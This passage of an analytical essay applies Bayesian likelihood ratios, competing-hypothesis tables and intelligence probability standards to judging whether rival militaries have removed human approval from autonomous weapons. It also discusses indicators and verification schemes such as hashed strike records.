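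Critics objected that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Zlotnick replies that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, and that hiding the disagreement doesn't make it less serious. He also cites research suggesting that people are better at judging a single piece of evidence than at combining many, which is a reason to combine the evidence arithmetically.

### A worked example with invented numbers

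The rival and all the numbers in this example are invented, so the result is not an estimate for China or Russia. An analyst considers a narrow claim, that some of the rival's weapons attack without human approval, and a broad claim, that its whole force has given up human control. The analyst gives each a starting probability of 20 per cent.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
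|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| A boastful sales brochure | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Repeated doctrine that commanders decide | 0.8 | 0.24 | 19% |
| Refusal to sign a treaty | 1.1 | 0.264 | 21% |
| A recovered drone that chose its own targets: narrow claim | 6 | 1.584 | 61% |
| The same drone: broad claim | 1.5 | 0.396 | 28% |

The brochure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because arms makers exaggerate whatever their army's rules are. An army that had stopped requiring approval might still tell its officers that commanders decide, though it would be a little less likely to. States that keep human control also refuse treaties. Together these three items raise the estimate by only one percentage point.

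The drone strongly supports the narrow claim. If the analyst were certain that it had chosen its own targets in an attack, the claim would be proved, so the ratio of 6 reflects the chance that investigators were wrong. The drone supports the broad claim much less, because an army with one experimental programme could lose such a drone while the rest of its units still required approval for every strike.

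Starting both claims at 20 per cent keeps the arithmetic simple, but it's too high for the broad claim. A whole force can't have given up control unless some of its weapons attack without approval, so the broad claim can't be the more probable of the two. If the analyst started it at 5 per cent, the same evidence would raise it to about 8 per cent.

The starting probability matters for the narrow claim too. Someone who began at 10 per cent would end at 41 per cent, and someone who began at 40 per cent would end at 81 per cent. Analysts should choose the starting probability before they write a vivid account of a swarm attack on a base. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* warns that a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so seem more probable.

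### Check the alternatives

American intelligence agencies already have rules for this kind of judgement. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the agencies, requires analysts to assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when major judgements are very uncertain. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out his well-known method for doing this. Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then work out which items help to tell the explanations apart.

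The method is better for finding alternatives than for adding up evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organization, half of whom got half a day's training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

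Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose that tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could compare. Training helped people consider how informative each fact was, which 20 of the trained analysts did, against eight of the untrained. But only three trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained ones. The method favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and gives no guidance on starting odds. The analysts were mostly new to the job and the puzzle was artificial, so the trial doesn't show how experienced staff would do on a real question about China.

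For autonomous weapons, the table should include *hedging*, an explanation that public debate often omits. A state may keep human approval but protect its freedom to drop it later, which would explain a refused treaty, a vague promise and a drone with an unused autonomous mode.

Zlotnick describes how such an explanation changes the value of later evidence. A large country threatens a small neighbour, puts its forces on alert and then moves troops to the border. By that stage, an analyst who doubts that it will invade already thinks it is applying extreme pressure. The troop movement is almost as likely under that explanation as under a planned invasion, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. Likewise, once an analyst believes that a rival is at least hedging, another vague statement in Geneva should barely change the estimate.

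### Mistakes in combining evidence

Multiplying ratios works only if each item adds something new. Mark Esper's speech, the Defense One article and the American AI commission's report all relied on the same advertising for Chinese drones. An analyst who counted them as three separate brochures would multiply by 1.2 three times and reach 28 per cent instead of 21 before examining any drone. The error is much larger with strong evidence. If three newspapers repeated one forensic finding and the analyst multiplied by 6 each time, the narrow claim would rise to 98 per cent.

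Reassuring evidence can mislead in the same way. Three studies of *PLA Daily* all draw on one newspaper, so they are not independent signs that Chinese commanders keep the final say. Counting the newspaper's message three times would lower the estimate in the example from 21 to about 14 per cent.

A lack of reports also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely the truth would be to come out. Suppose that if American drones regularly attacked people without human approval, there would be a 60 per cent chance that reporters had found out by now. The absence of such a story would then have a ratio of 0.4, enough to reduce a 20 per cent estimate that these attacks happen to 9 per cent. If the chance of discovery in China were only 5 per cent, the ratio would be 0.95 and the same estimate would fall to 19 per cent. If an army would hide strict rules as readily as lax ones, its secrecy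 has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate.

Evidence loses value as governments change their minds. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed it could not treat it as a permanent commitment. Elsa Kania's 2020 findings about the PLA's weapons should likewise count for less in an estimate made in late 2026.

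Some events can change a rival's policy without being evidence of it. President Kennedy warned Moscow in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Zlotnick points out that Kennedy hoped to prevent the shipment, so the warning should, if anything, have lowered an analyst's odds that missiles were coming. An analyst reasoning mechanically might have raised them, on the grounds that Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were coming. Similarly, President Trump's June 2026 order to revise the Pentagon's directive is poor evidence that rivals have dropped human control, but it might encourage them to do so.

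An analyst's existing opinion can also affect which reports he believes. Zlotnick suggests that analysts in 1962 may have distrusted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana because the analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would be so foolish. An analyst who already thinks Russia has no scruples may accept a Ukrainian account of a captured drone too easily, then treat it as confirmation of that view. One remedy is to remove the countries' names from the report and ask a colleague to judge how reliable it is.

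The arithmetic can't correct bad judgements about individual pieces of evidence. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of later CIA projects, reports that the results were less satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three problems studied. A rival's rules for autonomous weapons are probably at least as hard to judge, so the calculation is most useful for showing which assumption affects the answer most.

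### State the probability and the confidence separately

ODNI's standard assigns a fixed phrase to each probability range. "Unlikely" means 20–45 per cent and "likely" means 55–80 per cent, so the narrow claim is likely and the broad claim is unlikely. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) uses slightly different ranges, with gaps between them, but gives the same words for both results. It advises using words rather than exact figures in finished assessments because a figure such as 61 per cent looks more precise than the evidence usually allows. Analysts can follow this advice in the report and still keep the calculation on file for colleagues to check.

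Confidence is separate from probability. The British guidance defines it as how sound and stable the basis for a probability estimate is, and rates it high, moderate or low. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. In the example, the analyst should have low confidence in the 61 per cent, because it depends mostly on one wreck and a second examination could change the estimate.

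ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers easily confuse them. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained unexplained statements of confidence. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty.

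### Decide how probable is probable enough

A government's best choice depends on both the probability that the rival has given up human control and the harm each mistake would cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government can either match the rival, by letting its own weapons attack without human approval, or hold back. Matching a rival that has kept human control causes 3 units of harm, such as civilian deaths and accidental escalation. Holding back when the rival has given up control causes 7, mainly through lost battles. A correct choice causes none.

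If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected loss from holding back is 7*p* and the expected loss from matching is 3(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 30 per cent, so the government should match the rival if *p* is higher and hold back if it is lower.

The narrow claim, at 61 per cent, is well above the threshold. Holding back would have an expected loss of 4.3, compared with 1.2 for matching. On these numbers, the government could loosen the rule for weapons like the captured drone. The broad claim, at 28 per cent, is just below the threshold, so the government should not loosen its rules for the whole force. One captured drone is evidence for the narrow claim, but it is not enough to justify changing every rule.

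The answer for the broad claim would change if the drone's ratio were only slightly higher, at 1.7 instead of 1.5, because the probability would then be 31 per cent. The answer depends as much on the harm officials assign to acting and to holding back as on the evidence, and someone determined to act can always set the harm of holding back high enough to justify it. Officials should therefore write down their estimates of harm before they see the probability.

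Even if the claim is true, copying the rival may not be the best response, because the threshold compares only two options. If jammers and defensive guns cost 1 unit whether or not the claim is true, and fully protected against the rival's drones, they would be cheaper than matching even at 61 per cent. Real defences would protect less well, but a government has to compare them with matching before it can say that evidence about a rival justifies looser rules.

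Matching a rival can also escalate an arms race. The calculation leaves out this harm when the claim is true. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects that once one important state deploys autonomous weapons, others will rush to field systems that are likely to violate the law of war.

### Signs to watch

ODNI tells analysts to name indicators that would change their judgement, and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell them to look for opportunities to collect the missing information. An analyst should also write down a likelihood ratio for each indicator before it appears. Otherwise the analyst can easily decide afterwards that the theory predicted whatever happened.

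| Sign | Proposition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's revised directive drops senior review or the requirement for human judgement | Permission | Raises the estimate for the United States |
| A PLA instruction orders drones to break off when they lose contact | Permission | Lowers it for China |
| Engineers find software trained on types of target in a Chinese-made drone with no radio or cable | Capability | Raises it for China |
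| Wrecks with no link and with target-recognition code come from many Russian units, not just a few | Fielding | Raises it for Russia |
| PLA crews train on an attack drone's mode that needs no approval | Fielding | Raises it for China |
| Mission files from several wrecks show wide searches for whole classes of target | Use | Raises it for the army that launched them |
| Strike records show operators regularly rejecting the software's targets | Use | Lowers it for that weapon |
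| Exercises rehearse removing the approval step when communications fail | Wartime abandonment | Raises it for that army |
| An army under heavy jamming keeps requiring approval and accepts the loss of its drones | Wartime abandonment | Lowers it for that army |

Each sign should change the probability of its own proposition more than that of any other. Parades, treaty votes and speeches are not in the table because their likelihood ratios are too close to 1.

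### What inspection and incident reports could reveal

Inspectors can't prove before a war that a drone will wait for human approval. Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, points out that armed forces would consider an inspection of their software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

Nuclear inspectors could measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable test for AI. Some try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods don't yet produce evidence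 that all experts would accept.

Investigators can learn more after an attack. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that a drone without a specialized AI chip probably lacks autonomous capabilities. He also considers a missing receiver strong evidence of autonomous operation. But as with the wrecks in Ukraine, a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need a receiver either.

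Sensors could also record how drones behave. If a swarm reacts within a fraction of a second, or hundreds of drones change course separately as events unfold, people are unlikely to be making each decision. But self-destruct charges and encryption can prevent engineers from learning much from the wreckage, and accounts of an attack may stay disputed. In 2021, for example, a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

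Altmann proposes a way for armies to prove afterwards that a person controlled an attack:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and every command. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each recording into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the recording would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from the code.
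3. An international organization collects the codes while the army keeps the recordings.
4. Months later, when the recordings no longer have military value, the organization asks for some of them and checks them against the codes.

The army could not rewrite its records after a bad strike, and its enemy would learn nothing useful during the battle. But the scheme shows only that an operator gave a command. Even if the recordings showed that he spent two seconds on each target, someone would still have to decide whether that was meaningful control. An army could also leave an autonomous attack out of its records, so Altmann would let other states challenge suspicious attacks. He accepts that researchers still need to study ways of cheating. Armies might use similar codes to seal the mission files of weapons such as the Harpy, whose crews exercise control only before launch.

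If a drone attacks the wrong ship because its software failed, the other side may wrongly conclude that its enemy has removed human control or chosen to escalate. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an incident-reporting system like aviation's to make that mistake less likely. Governments would keep the technical details secret but tell civilian overseers that the incident had happened, who was accountable and what had been corrected. A report from the military responsible would be weak evidence by itself, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it a malfunction. The report would be more convincing if the military grounded the same model of drone the next day.

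States have made only a modest start on such records. The final report of the 2026 summit in Spain recommended that militaries document how they make decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise online. An adviser on the process told Waldersee of Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the summit's declaration was not binding. The UN expert group could go further in the text it must draft by the end of 2028. If states agreed to keep sealed records of attacks, an army's refusal to open them would be much better evidence than its refusal to sign a treaty is now.
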